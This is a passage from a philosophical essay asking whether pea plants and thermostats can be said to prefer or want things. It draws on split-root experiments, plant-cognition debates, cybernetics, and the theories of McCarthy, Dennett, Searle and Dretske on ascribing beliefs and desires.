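If two pots both have an average level of 1, the root in the constant pot grows 5.9 mm a week. The variable pot alternates between 0 and 2, so its root grows nothing one week and 20 mm the next, an average of 10 mm. The plant ends up with 63% of its new root in the variable pot. If the average is 8 instead, the root in the constant pot grows 80 mm a week. If the variable pot alternates between 4 and 12, its root grows 50 mm one week and 90 mm the next, an average of 70 mm, so the constant pot ends up with more new root.

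This is an instance of Jensen's inequality, a theorem about averages of curved functions. If the level has mean μ and variance σ², then for moderate fluctuations

$$\text{average growth}\approx g(\mu)+\tfrac{1}{2}\,g''(\mu)\,\sigma^2$$

where *g″* measures the curvature. It is positive where the curve is convex, so variation adds to growth there, and negative where the curve is concave. Growth therefore depends on the variance even though nothing in the plant registers it. Each root responds to its own pot week by week, and neither root compares its pot with the other.

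Dener and colleagues raise a more complicated possibility involving effects in the whole plant as well as the single root. A plant that is short of nitrogen overall might, for example, respond to a nitrogen-rich week with a burst of growth that a well-fed plant would not produce. They also note that some animals respond to risk because of the way they perceive and learn, without having evolved to do so.

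Botanists could test the simple version by measuring growth at a series of constant concentrations and using the resulting curve to predict growth in a variable pot. If real roots departed from the prediction, the curve alone could not explain their growth. A match would not rule out an adaptation, since natural selection might have favoured that shape of curve because it helps plants in patchy soil. But it would remove any reason to think that the plant weighs one pot against the other.

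### Rising nutrients and a disputed case of learning

An earlier experiment is harder to explain with such a curve. Shemesh, Arbiv and colleagues (2010), in *The Effects of Nutrient Dynamics on Root Patch Choice*, grew 360 split-root peas in a glasshouse in Israel and put each root on one of five feeding schedules. Three schedules were steady, at 0.025, 0.125 or 0.225 grams of fertiliser per litre. A fourth rose in weekly steps from the lowest of these levels to the highest, and a fifth fell from the highest to the lowest. Each of the 15 possible pairings had 24 plants.

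On steady schedules, the plants grew more root in the richer pot, as expected. But they also grew more root in pots where nutrients were rising. The researchers harvested some plants halfway through the nine weeks. Those with one root in a rising pot and one in a falling pot had 27% more root in the rising pot, although the falling pot had provided more than twice as much fertiliser and had never been the poorer of the two. By the end, plants had more root in the rising pot even if their other root had been on the richest steady schedule. When a falling pot was paired with a steady pot that supplied the same total, the root in the falling pot weighed 16% less.

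If growth depended only on the current concentration, the halfway result should have been the opposite, so some trace of earlier concentrations apparently affected later growth. The trace could be simple. Swimming bacteria, which Shemesh and colleagues mention as a precedent, also detect whether food is increasing by registering its concentration at different moments. Shemesh and colleagues suggest that a plant which responds to trends can anticipate future supplies. "Anticipate" can mean only that rising supplies often go on rising, so growing towards them tends to help the plant. That benefit is uncertain here, because the rising and falling schedules had little effect on the plants' total growth or reproduction.

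The result bears on one common argument against plant cognition. As Segundo-Ortin and Calvo report in *Are plants cognitive?*, the philosopher Fred Adams holds that plants respond to the here and now in a hardwired, inflexible way. The peas responded to more than the here and now, but they may still have been hardwired, since a fixed rule could compare this week's concentration with last week's.

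Learning would be a bigger step. In 2016 the ecologist Monica Gagliano and her colleagues reported that peas could learn by association, as Pavlov's dogs learned to salivate at a sound that signalled food. They grew seedlings in Y-shaped mazes and for three days used the breeze from a fan to signal which arm the light would come from. When they later ran the fan alone, most trained seedlings grew into the arm where the fan's position predicted light. Untrained seedlings grew towards where the light had last been.

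In 2020 the biologist Kasey Markel repeated the experiment with more plants, and the person scoring the results did not know how each plant had been trained. He found no sign of learning. Gagliano and her colleagues replied that his protocol was unsuitable for testing it. One positive result followed by a larger negative one is weak support for such a surprising claim. Whether peas can learn this way matters to the question of wanting because Schroeder identifies desire with the use of representations in reward-based learning. A pea that had learned to follow a breeze to the light would show at least something related to that, which the split-root experiments do not.

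### Intelligent, intentional or neither

According to Baldassarri's *Life as we don't know it* (2026), Plato believed that plants desire food. Aristotle thought they were capable only of nutrition, growth and reproduction.

The Edinburgh botanist Anthony Trewavas has argued since 2003 that plants are intelligent. In *Aspects of plant intelligence (ii)* (2026), he defines intelligence as adaptively variable behaviour during the lifetime of the individual. He calls behaviour adaptive if it improves the chance of survival in the wild. One of his examples is *Polygonum cespitosum*, a relative of buckwheat, whose seedlings grow far more root and far less shoot in dry soil, and much larger leaves in shade. He also describes plants as purposeful agents throughout their life cycle.

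Peas that grow towards better soil are intelligent by this definition, and so is a zebra that runs from a lion. Trewavas accepts that life itself is then intelligent. But if every living thing is intelligent, calling peas intelligent does not help us decide whether they resemble people in some way that bacteria do not. He argues that plants also meet a dictionary definition of intelligence as the ability to perceive something and understand its meaning. He uses "meaning" in a biological sense, as a match between a signal and a function, so a root that grows in response to drought has understood what drought means. Someone who doubts that roots understand anything will want a reason to accept this sense of "meaning", and the plant's survival is not one.

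A group of psychologists at the University of Padua goes further and ascribes intentions to peas. *Motor cognition in plants* (Bonato, Castiello and colleagues, 2024) reviews experiments in which the group filmed climbing peas and tracked their movements in three dimensions. The shoots of a climbing plant sweep round in irregular loops until their tendrils meet something to hold. In one study the researchers gave the peas a thin pole, a thick pole, a photograph of a pole or nothing. With a real pole nearby, the plants turned towards it, and their tendrils moved faster and opened wider if the pole was thin. The photographs made no difference. When a plant had two poles nearby, it tended to move towards the thinner one.

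The group also planted two peas with a pole between them. The plant that moved faster caught the pole, and the other turned away. Without a pole, two peas twined around each other, one bending over and the other grasping. Bonato and colleagues call the first case a social intention and see some form of shared intention in the second.

These experiments are good evidence that the movements are goal-directed, but much weaker evidence that the plants have intentions. The researchers infer an intention from the way the movement changes with the surroundings, but a neighbouring plant changes the surroundings by casting shade and sharing the soil. Their own work suggests a simpler explanation for some of the effects. When they raised a pole clear of the soil, the plants could no longer find it or adjust to its thickness, so the roots seem to detect the pole. If so, a photograph may have failed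 to attract the peas because no part of it reached their roots, rather than because they judged it impossible to grasp.

Other plant biologists reject this way of thinking about plants. In *Plants Neither Possess nor Require Consciousness* (2019), Lincoln Taiz and seven co-authors argued that only animals with sufficiently complex brains are likely to be conscious, and that plants, which have no neurons, are not. On pleasure-based theories, this counts against the claim that peas have desires, since a plant that feels nothing cannot be pleased by a pot. It matters less on the dispositional theory, which does not require feeling.

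Rosciglione (2026), in *Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution*, denies that plants are intelligent in the sense of solving problems consciously or deliberately, but leaves room for a minimal kind of cognition. Her criteria are that a plant combines several signals, selects flexibly among responses, uses information beyond the immediate stimulus, and adjusts as a whole in a way that a simple stimulus and response cannot describe. These criteria separate two of the pea results that both look like choices. The response to rising nutrients uses information from the past, while the response to a variable pot, if a growth curve explains it, is just the sum of two roots' reactions to their surroundings.

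Alex Kacelnik, who co-authored the 2016 experiment, takes a middle position. He told Oxford University that the team did not conclude that plants are intelligent in the sense used for people or other animals, but that the findings led them to model a pea's decisions as they would an intelligent agent's. Such a model can predict a pea's behavior whether or not the pea decides anything. Lee's *What is cognitive about plant cognition* similarly suggests that the value of the cognitive approach may lie more in guiding research into what plants can do and how they do it than in settling whether they are truly cognitive.

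### "Prefers" as nonsense, metaphor or technical term

The university's announcement of the 2016 experiment puts "prefer" in quotation marks when describing the researchers' question about the plants. Biologists often use the word without them. Carrie Figdor's book *Pieces of Mind* (2018) is about how to understand such words when scientists use them in earnest. Its thesis, Literalism, is that they refer to the same capacities in plants, cells and people.

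Figdor's Literalism is only the claim that the new uses are true or false in the ordinary way and mean the same as they do when applied to people. She explains in *3. Literalism (Expanded Somewhat)* that the new uses might all be false, so a Literalist need not think that peas have preferences. A Literalist could accept the growth-curve explanation and conclude that "the pea plant prefers the variable pot" is literal and false.

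Figdor argues largely by elimination. García Rodríguez (2020), in *Cognition beyond the human domain*, sets out the options as answers to three questions: whether the sentence is meaningful, whether it uses "prefers" literally, and whether the literal use refers to the same property as it does in people. Answering "no" to the first gives the nonsense reading, "no" to the second gives metaphor, and "no" to the third gives what Figdor calls the technical reading. Literalism is a "yes" to all three.

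The neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker defend the nonsense reading for neuroscience. They argue that it makes no sense to say that a brain believes or decides, because the rules for using these words tie them to what whole creatures do. This argument cannot apply to a pea plant, which is a whole organism. But they also hold, following Ludwig Wittgenstein, that such words make sense only for living people and things that behave like them, and this view could apply to pea plants. Figdor replies that the rules have changed, partly because scientists now have mathematical models that apply far beyond people.

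Botanists who hear that a pea prefers the variable pot know what to expect when they weigh the roots, and they can say what result would prove the claim wrong. They could do neither if the sentence were nonsense. Bennett and Hacker might answer that the botanists have understood only "the pea grows more root in the variable pot". They may be right, but they would then be giving the sentence a meaning, not showing that it is nonsense.

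On another reading, the sentence is a metaphor. Figdor objects that every reason given for this reading already assumes that Literalism is false. One common test for metaphor is whether a sentence sounds incongruous when taken literally, as "Juliet is the sun" does. Many biologists find nothing odd in saying that a pea plant prefers something. People who do find it odd may be assuming that preferring is essentially human, which is the point at issue.

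Another possible test is to replace the word with a plain description, though being able to do so does not by itself show that the word was a metaphor. When Dawkins's gene "manipulates" others, the literal translation is duller, which suggests that the original carried something extra. "The pea grew more root in the variable pot" also leaves out any hint of a mind, and it keeps everything the researchers measured. But economists often describe a shopper's preferences entirely by what she picks at which prices, and saying that she prefers apples is still not a metaphor.

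On the technical reading, "prefer", like "jade", is used literally for two different things. Figdor regards this as the strongest rival to her view and distinguishes two forms. In one, the word refers to a mere pattern of behaviour in plants and to a real mental state in people. In the other, it refers in plants to a weaker property that lacks whatever makes the human state fully mental. In *4. The Technical View, and Summing Up*, Figdor asks for a principled reason to draw either distinction between humans and other species. If a behaviourist account is good enough for plants, she thinks it should apply to people too. She compares calling the plant property weaker to calling a mantis shrimp's vision inferior to ours when it is only different.

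Machery (2020), in *What do plants and bacteria want?*, avoids much of this objection. He argues that most of these uses merely extend senses the words already had, and that those senses may have been behaviourist. This is plausible for "prefer". A host who says that his guests preferred the red wine may mean only that they drank more of it. If a biologist uses the word in that sense, it applies to guests and peas alike, and she does not need to draw a line between people and plants. The sentence about the pea can then be literally true even if the pea is not in the state Nora is in when she would rather have tea than coffee. On this account, science has not changed the concept much, whereas Figdor thinks a radical change is under way.

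Figdor's treatment of weaker properties also has a gap, because her argument by elimination does not rule out a capacity that is merely similar to the human one. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that a plant's capacity might be adjacent to ours without being a lesser version of it. Comparative psychologists already work on this assumption and generally accept that different animals have different varieties of a capacity. The reviewer mentions echolocation, which scientists discovered in bats and later found some reason to ascribe to people, though people do it differently. A pea's way of dividing its roots might likewise be a separate capacity, close enough to preferring to explain why the word comes naturally.

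García Rodríguez proposes another alternative, the No-Core view. He thinks mental categories are more like fruit than gold. Every sample of gold shares an essence, its atomic number, while fruits have various features from an open-ended list, though not always the same ones. He lists eight features that bear on cognition, such as flexible behaviour, conscious feeling and conceptual content. People have all eight. Plants clearly have one, flexible and complex behaviour, and may have another, following communal norms, but they lack empathy and mental states that others can directly see. He finds no discussion of plants in Figdor's book for the other four. He concludes that plants belong to the category as atypical members.

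Figdor replied that she does not believe in essences of this kind either, so the No-Core view is compatible with Literalism. She wondered, though, whether "untypical" was another word for "weaker". García Rodríguez (2020), in *Reply to Figdor*, answered that a cucumber is an untypical fruit but not a lesser one. The reply is fair, and it leaves their positions close together. It also makes membership easy, because if one feature from an open-ended list is enough, it is hard to say what a plant would have to lack to be left out.

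### Whether the literal reading has earned its place

Figdor argues for Literalism by elimination, but her list of options has gaps, which weakens the argument. The gaps matter somewhat less because she treats Literalism as the default. She thinks we should take scientists to mean what they say until someone shows otherwise. She also has a positive argument, which starts from mathematical models.

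Figdor's main example is the drift-diffusion model of decision-making, which psychologists developed for people. In this model, someone judging which of two blurred images contains a face gathers evidence until it reaches a threshold, then answers. The model represents the evidence as a random walk that drifts towards the correct answer, more slowly when the images are harder to tell apart. It predicts how speed and accuracy vary with difficulty. In 2014 researchers found that it also fitted fruit flies choosing between two strengths of an odour. Figdor infers that "decide" refers to the same process in flies and people.

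García Rodríguez notes that she discusses no such model for plants. Risk-sensitivity theory could fill the gap, since biologists have tested it on people, birds and insects, and it correctly predicted when the peas would switch pots. The shape of the growth curve might even seem to strengthen her case. Economists represent a cautious person with a concave curve relating money to its value for that person, which implies that the person will turn down a fair gamble. By the same mathematics, a concave growth curve makes a pea put more root in the constant pot.

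Drayson (2020), in *Why I am not a Literalist*, explains why this is not enough. Engineers use the equations for flowing liquids to predict road traffic, because density and speed are related in the same way in both, but nobody concludes that traffic is a liquid. A model can fit two things because they share a mathematical pattern, while leaving out everything else about them.

The economist's curve summarises how a person ranks options that she can compare. The invented growth curve yields the same switch between gambling and caution, even though the two roots it describes never compare anything. Dener and colleagues also report that risk-sensitivity theory fits the results for animals rather poorly. If fitting the theory were a good measure of having preferences, the evidence for them would be stronger in peas than in many birds. Shemesh, quoted by Gizmodo, said that the experiment "raises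 a question, not about plants, but about animals and humans". On this reading, the result is a reason to be more careful about attributing preferences to an animal that gambles when it is hungry.

Drayson adds that the evidence from one model must be weighed against evidence from others. Psychologists also model decisions as a sequence in which someone sets a goal, recalls the options and applies a rule, and neuroscientists model the brain activity involved. These models do not fit flies, and they fit peas even less. Figdor regards them as biased towards people. Drayson replies that the drift-diffusion model also began with people, and that models of information processing are not even restricted to living things.

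García Rodríguez objects instead that the argument assumes what it needs to prove. Suppose that everyone in a town but one person has died and been replaced by automata that look and behave just like them. The survivor reasons that his neighbours have minds, since that is the simplest explanation of their behaviour, and he is wrong. Simplicity can help us decide what a creature is thinking once we have granted that it thinks, but it cannot settle whether the creature thinks at all.

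Figdor answered that her case rests mainly on scientific practice. Scientists who extend a model to flies assume that the flies are deciding, and she sees nothing wrong with that. García Rodríguez agreed that the scientists do nothing wrong, because they are not trying to find out whether flies can decide. A philosopher who relies on their assumption to answer that question is in a different position. Similarly, Dener and colleagues tested whether a theory about risk would predict root growth in peas. The prediction succeeded, but that doesn't settle whether the plants prefer anything. In *Why literalism is still the best game in town* (2020), Figdor responded to Drayson, Machery and a third critic, Eric Schwitzgebel, and maintained her position.

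Her challenge to draw a line without begging the question remains, but one can meet it without starting from people. Matthen, in *PLANTS SENSE. BUT ONLY ANIMALS PERCEIVE*, credits all living things with sensory capacities but reserves perception for animals, so his line puts people and spiders on the same side. The dispositional theory of desire suggests another line, since it ties wanting to belief. For example, whether Nora heads for the kettle or the café depends on where she thinks she can get tea and whether she still wants it.

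Psychologists can test for something like this in creatures that cannot talk. In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then put them off the pellets by letting them eat some and injecting them with a drug that made them ill. When the rats next had access to the lever, they pressed it less, although no pellets came out and pressing had never made them ill. Apparently they had been pressing to get the pellets, and had less reason to press once they no longer liked them. None of the pea experiments tests whether an action depends in this way on the value of its result.

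This test does not favour human beings, because people also fail it when they act out of habit, as when someone flicks a light switch during a power cut. It would therefore put the flick of the switch closer to the pea's roots than to Nora's trip to the café. Figdor could reply that "prefer" covers both behaviour that passes the test and behaviour that fails it, and that the test picks out only one way of preferring. But to defend that reply she would have to say what all cases of preferring have in common, and she does not say in her book what the word refers to, as the reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews observes.

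## Thermostats: wanting as a way to predict behaviour

### Purpose as negative feedback

Botanists do not yet know how a pea divides its growth between two pots, but engineers can explain everything a thermostat does. More experiments would therefore not settle a disagreement about whether a thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees.

An old-fashioned wall thermostat measures temperature with a strip of two metals, which bends as it warms because one metal expands more than the other. The dial sets how far the strip must bend to open or close an electrical contact, which amounts to comparing the room's temperature with the set point. The contact switches the heating on or off, the room warms or cools, and the strip bends again. Thermostats usually switch the heating on slightly below the set point and off slightly above it, for example at 19 and 21 degrees when set to 20, so that the heating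 doesn't keep flicking on and off.

An invented house shows what this loop achieves. Suppose that the heating can keep a room up to 30 degrees warmer than the air outside, and that the room's temperature *T* changes as follows:

$$\frac{dT}{dt}=\frac{T_{\text{out}}+30u-T}{10}$$

Time is in hours, and *u* is 1 when the heating is on and 0 when it is off. If it is 5 degrees outside, the heating runs for 80 minutes and then stays off for 80 minutes. At −5, it runs for about four hours and stays off for 48 minutes. The room stays between 19 and 21 degrees in both cases. Below −9, the heating can't get the room to 21, so it never switches off. At −15, the room settles at 15.

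Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, used loops like this to argue that purpose is a legitimate scientific concept. They called active behaviour purposeful if one can interpret it as directed at a goal, and teleological if negative feedback also controls it, meaning that the system corrects its behaviour according to its remaining distance from the goal. A torpedo that seeks its target is purposeful in this sense. A clockmaker builds a clock for a purpose, but the clock's own behaviour isn't purposeful, because its hands don't move towards any final state.

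Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics* traces the idea to an unsuccessful wartime project to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. Engineers had long used negative feedback in thermostats and steam-engine governors. The new step was to apply the same analysis to machines, animals and people.

Scientists distrusted talk of purpose partly because it seemed to make a later event cause an earlier one. The feedback account avoids this because the thermostat's cold strip turns the heating on at eight o'clock, before the room is warm at nine. Rosenblueth and colleagues also used the account to suggest that the cerebellum's main function is to control feedback. When a patient with a damaged cerebellum lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as the glass nears the mouth, much as a badly designed machine overshoots its target, corrects too far and overshoots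 again. Their account of how a healthy person lifts the glass is close to what Frankfurt later called guidance.

Feedback has gaps as a definition of purpose, though. Rosenblueth and colleagues wrote that a purposeful system needs signals from its goal. A thermostat gets signals from the room as it is now, but its goal, a room at 20 degrees, may not exist yet. The philosopher Israel Scheffler raised the same difficulty in 1959 with the example of a cat waiting at a mousehole that has no mouse in it to send a signal. Engineers avoid the problem by storing the goal in the system as a set point, and for a thermostat a position on a dial is enough. The cat's set point would have to represent a mouse, and feedback alone does not explain how anything can represent something else.

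### McCarthy's thermostat

According to the dispositional theory of desire, a thermostat that wants warmth must also have beliefs. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy ascribed three possible beliefs to a simple thermostat: the room is too cold, too hot, or OK. He also ascribed one goal to it, that the room should be OK. He added that it has no opinion about whether the heating is on or who won the Battle of Waterloo, and no beliefs about its own beliefs.

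McCarthy considered it legitimate to ascribe a mental quality to a machine if the ascription expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. He considered it useful if it helps us understand the machine's structure, predict its behaviour, or repair or improve it. He thought that ascribing beliefs to a thermostat was legitimate but of little use, because anyone can understand a thermostat without them. He chose the example partly because it is simple and partly to provoke people who regarded all such talk as sloppy.

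John McCarthy found some use in ascribing beliefs even to thermostats. Thermostats measure temperature by different mechanisms, but the same three beliefs fit all of them (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK). When part of his own house became too hot, he asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was cold there or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was cold. Neither was mistaken. A controller had tried to turn off the hot water, but a valve was stuck.

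Ascribing beliefs as well as a goal helps to diagnose a fault. The thermostat in the engineer's cold bedroom hangs above a radiator, so it switches the heating off too early. We can describe this as a false belief that the room is warm, with the desire for 20 degrees unchanged. We can then correct the belief by moving the thermostat to another wall, or change the desire by turning the dial.

But the thermostat has no beliefs about how to warm a room. If someone connected it to an air conditioner by mistake, it would keep cooling a cold room indefinitely. Nora connects the kettle with tea, and the lever-pressing rats apparently connected the lever with pellets. A thermostat has one fixed response, and its maker's knowledge of furnaces takes the place of a belief.

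This makes it doubtful that McCarthy's ascription is legitimate by his own definition. If we learn that Nora believes the room is too cold, we can expect her to put on a jumper, close the window, or agree when someone else complains. We can expect only a contact to close if we learn that a thermostat "believes" it. The two ascriptions share some information, but we learn far more from the one about Nora. McCarthy tried to prevent this objection by ascribing mental qualities one at a time and refusing to consider objections of the form "unless it also does X". That is a sensible way to study machines with a few of our abilities. But if belief partly consists in its connections with many other states and actions, we can't ascribe it to something that lacks nearly all of them.

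### Dennett's three stances

Daniel Dennett had published a similar view in 1971 and later developed it into a theory of what minds are. He distinguished three strategies for predicting what something will do, all of which work on a thermostat.

- From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and the state of the parts. Someone who knows how fast the two metals expand and where the contact sits can calculate the temperature at which the strip will touch it.
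- From the design stance, we assume that the device works as its designer meant it to. Someone who has read the manual can predict that the heating will come on at 19 degrees without knowing whether there is a metal strip or a chip inside.
- From the intentional stance, we treat the device as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predict that it will do whatever best serves those wants if those beliefs are true. The thermostat wants 20 degrees and believes that the room is colder, so it will turn on the heating.

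Moving from the physical stance to the design stance, and then to the intentional stance, makes prediction easier but adds a risk of error. We can't rely on the manual to predict what a thermostat with a corroded contact will do, and treating the device as rational gives the wrong answer if the designer made a mistake. When a prediction fails, we return to a more detailed stance to find out why, as McCarthy did with his hot-water system.

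In "True Believers" (1981), Dennett claimed that having beliefs and desires is being a system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and in quantity. This view, which philosophers call interpretivism, is much stronger than the claim that the stance saves time. It seems to put thermostats and people in the same category, and Dennett accepted that they differ only in degree.

Dennett supported this by describing a series of improvements to a thermostat. The basic device would work just as well in a tank of water, so nothing ties its states to rooms. In his example, an engineer then adds a camera to detect people shivering, and enough knowledge of geography for the device to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December. It also gains new ways to act, such as buying fuel or checking the draught-proofing. With each addition, the device would suit fewer other surroundings, and its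 states become harder to interpret as being about anything but the warmth of a house. The series ends with us, and Dennett thought that real beliefs do not suddenly appear at any stage in it.

McCarthy compared ascribing beliefs to solving a cryptogram, a message in code. Nobody can prove that a solution is the only one, but two different solutions almost never fit unless the message is very short. A thermostat's behaviour is like a very short message, so the beliefs "too cold", "the strip is straight" and "time to close the contact" all fit it equally well.

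In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett responded to the suspicion that the beliefs are only in the interpreter's mind. He argued that a pattern really exists in some data if there is a description of the data that is shorter than a list of every item. His main example was the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off according to how many of their neighbours are on. Some groups of cells, called gliders, keep their shape as they drift across the grid. Someone who notices the gliders can predict what will happen much faster than someone who calculates each cell, although the rule is defined only in terms of cells.

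McCarthy had used the same game to argue that ascribing purposes would be useful even in a world with fully known physics. He imagined competing robots made of Life cells. Although the robots knew the game's rule, he thought they would still have to predict their rivals by ascribing beliefs and goals to them, because calculating every cell would take too long.

The examples support Dennett's claim that such patterns are real. Someone who recorded the temperature of the invented room every minute for a winter could summarise thousands of readings with the phrase "kept between 19 and 21". It is harder to say whether that pattern amounts to wanting.

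### The stone and the apple

Being predictable is not enough for having desires, because then a stone would have them. We could say that it wants to lie still and predict its behaviour very well. Dennett considered a lectern that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. He replied that describing it this way gives us no predictions we did not already have. McCarthy similarly preferred the simplest ascription of beliefs to a system, partly to avoid ascribing any to stones.

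Lederman and Mahowald's *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) makes this kind of reply more precise. It describes interpretivism as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if its behaviour is well explained by the hypothesis that it has them and is rational. Roughly, that hypothesis must be sufficiently simpler than the alternatives and give accurate enough predictions across a wide enough range of cases that could have arisen but did not.

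Their example is an apple that falls from a tree. "The apple wants to reach the ground" is about as simple as an explanation by gravity, but it predicts less accurately when the circumstances vary. If the apple wanted to reach the ground, it would move to the edge after landing on a flat shed roof, but it stays put. We could add that the apple believes there is no way down, but then we would need another belief for an apple on a sloping roof. The explanation would no longer be simple, and it would only match what gravity already predicts.

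The stone fails in a similar way. If it wanted to lie in a particular spot, we would expect it to return after someone kicked it. If it only wants to lie wherever it happens to be, that desire fits every case but adds nothing to the physics of friction. By contrast, saying that a woman buying coffee wants coffee helps us predict what she will do. If the café were closed, we would expect her to go to another one. An explanation based on her cells would be enormously complicated, and Lederman and Mahowald doubt that it would be accurate enough in other cases to justify the complexity.

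How well "it wants 20 degrees" predicts a thermostat's behaviour depends on what we compare it with. It does far better than a calculation based on the metals in the strip, since it lets us predict the room's temperature in most weather without that calculation. But "it switches on at 19 and off at 21" is just as short and more accurate, and it also gives the right answer when someone holds a candle under the device or wires it to an air conditioner. Nobody has a similarly short and accurate alternative for predicting what people do. So an interpretivist who requires an ascription of wanting to do better than the best available description, not just better than physics, can deny that thermostats want anything without drawing a line between machines and living things.

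Dennett's talk of degrees and the repeated "sufficiently" in Lederman and Mahowald's test both leave it vague which things have wants. That need not be a defect, since many ordinary words are vague. It would be worse if the test measured the wrong thing, because making it more precise wouldn't fix that.

Under Dennett's interpretivism, whether something has beliefs depends on its behaviour and surroundings, and only indirectly on what is inside it. Schwitzgebel points out in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”* that a figure made of solid balsa wood would therefore have beliefs if it always acted and reacted exactly as a believer does, although such a figure is physically impossible.

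Schwitzgebel is not bothered by the balsa wood, because he argues that we care what people believe in order to know how they will act, what they will feel and what they will infer, and that we hardly care about the machinery underneath. If a friend turned out to have very unusual machinery but was still disposed to act, feel and think as before, we would want to keep using the word "belief" for her. But because the relevant dispositions include feelings as well as actions, he thinks that something without consciousness could be at best a borderline believer. He suggests the term "belief*" for what such a system might have, and Chalmers's quasi-desires are a similar device. A thermostat has so few of the relevant dispositions that it would barely qualify even for belief*.

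### Genuine and as-if wants

The American philosopher John Searle rejected this approach. In a passage quoted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), he recalls asking McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had. McCarthy listed the three beliefs, and Searle writes that he admired McCarthy's courage. Searle held that any study of the mind begins from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats do not, and that if a theory implies otherwise, that is a reason to reject it.

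His positive account concerns intentionality, the philosophers' term for the way a mental state is about something, as Nora's desire is about tea. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he distinguished the intrinsic intentionality of a thirsty person from the as-if intentionality of a lawn that people call thirsty because it needs watering. Calling the lawn thirsty is a figure of speech and ascribes no mental state to it. He also described derived intentionality, which a sentence has because speakers use it to mean something. On this account, the "20" on a thermostat's dial really refers to a temperature, but only because people use it that way, and the device's desire for that temperature is only as-if.

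Searle argued that anyone who rejects this distinction will have to ascribe minds to everything, since we can describe water running downhill as seeking the easiest route. The test with the apple answers this well, because it lets an interpretivist exclude water without appealing to anything hidden inside it. It doesn't answer his more basic objection, that a successful prediction shows how a thing behaves but not whether it is in the state we ascribe to it. Searle's own criterion is a connection with consciousness, but he needs a further argument to persuade someone who doubts that a want has to be even potentially conscious.

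Fred Dretske, another American philosopher, offered a criterion for agency that does not mention consciousness. In "Machines, Plants and Animals" (1999), he argued that for a system to count as an agent acting for a reason, a state inside it must cause its behaviour because of what the state means. A state can have a meaning and cause behaviour without meeting this criterion. Similarly, a soprano can shatter a glass by singing a word at a certain pitch. The word has a meaning, but the glass would have broken just as easily if she had sung nonsense at that pitch.

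The bend of the strip in a thermostat reliably indicates the room's temperature. It also closes the contact, because an engineer put the contact there. The engineer chose that spot because of what the bend indicates, so what it indicates explains the engineer's choice rather than the thermostat's behaviour. Dretske gave natural selection the engineer's role in plants. A root may grow in response to drought because this helped the plant's ancestors, but the plant did not learn this response during its own life.

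Learning can meet Dretske's condition. Suppose a bird eats a monarch butterfly, which is poisonous, and vomits. From then on it avoids butterflies that look like monarchs. A brain state that indicates this kind of butterfly has come to control the bird's behaviour because of what it indicates. The bird's own experience made this connection, so no designer or ancestor had to.

This condition explains why the disputed experiments on learning in peas matter more than the ones on root growth. It also has unwelcome results. A spider that walks competently without having learned to would not be acting for reasons, although Frankfurt and Burge regard such movements as the spider's own. An exact copy of the bird, assembled a moment ago, would avoid monarchs without having any reason to, because it has never learned anything. Schwitzgebel rejects this kind of result because he thinks a believer's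 history doesn't matter as long as its dispositions are right.

Learning also no longer clearly separates animals from heating controls. Some thermostats record how long a house takes to warm up and start the heating earlier on cold mornings. A stored number then comes to control the heating because of what it indicates about the house. Dretske could reply that the manufacturer and the owner still set the standard of success, warmth at seven o'clock. That may be right, but it adds a requirement about where goals come from, which learning alone does not meet.

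Dennett thought that no such requirement would favour people. In "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality" (1987), he asked readers to imagine building a robot to protect them while they hibernate until the twenty-fifth century. Because they can't foresee every danger, they equip it to find energy, avoid threats and form its own plans. Searle would have to say that the robot's goals are derived from its builders', however cleverly it pursues them. But according to Dawkins, our bodies are survival machines that natural selection built for genes. Dennett argued that if being built to serve another's purpose makes the robot's intentionality derived, ours is derived too.

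An obvious reply is that the robot's builders had real intentions for it to inherit, whereas natural selection has none, as Midgley and Okasha would insist, so our intentionality can't literally be derived from selection. But this doesn't show that ours comes from some special source. If people's goals arose from a process that had none, a defender of Searle has to explain why a process of design could not also produce something with goals of its own. Dennett's argument is effective against the idea that an artefact must lack real wants because someone made it, but it gives much less support to the idea that a thermostat has them.

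### Levin and Resnik's engineering test

The biologist Michael Levin and the ethicist David Resnik apply a similar approach to cells and tissues in *Mind Everywhere* (2026). They define an agent as a system that can promote its goals, and a goal as an outcome that an agent promotes. These definitions are circular, but Levin and Resnik resolve this by adding that a goal exists whenever the tools of control theory, behavioural science and similar fields help someone predict and control a system well. An agent need not be conscious or alive. Cells, companies and computer programs can all qualify, and a thermostat does.

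They treat intelligence as the capacity to achieve a goal by different means, and think it comes in degrees. The minimum is persistence and plasticity, roughly the ability to keep working towards a goal despite difficulties and to reach it from different starting points. They say a thermostat has both and a lump of granite has neither. Abilities above this minimum include learning, planning, language and moral judgement. A system's place on this scale affects how best to influence it. People respond to arguments and dogs to rewards, but to change what a clock does, someone has to move its parts.

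The main evidence comes from biology. Planarian flatworms exposed to barium lose their heads, then grow new ones that tolerate barium by changing the activity of a handful of genes. Researchers have also used a one-day stimulus to start a leg regrowing, a process that took a year and a half. Levin and Resnik argue that biologists make discoveries like the leg regrowth by looking for the signals that lead cells to build a leg, without trying to direct each cell. They would judge a description partly by how much control it gives relative to the intervention required.

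They answer five objections. They say they are pluralists who don't want to discard existing explanations, and that natural selection or simple mechanisms may be the best explanation in many cases. They deny that their view conflicts with materialism, because they do not believe in minds separate from physical processes. They answer the objection that cells merely follow the laws of chemistry by noting that brains do too, so following those laws can't rule out intelligence. They deny mistaking complexity for intelligence, because they would ascribe an ability only after experiments that disturb the system had revealed it. Finally, they think cognition without brains is unsurprising, since ion channels and other mechanisms that brains use are much older than brains.

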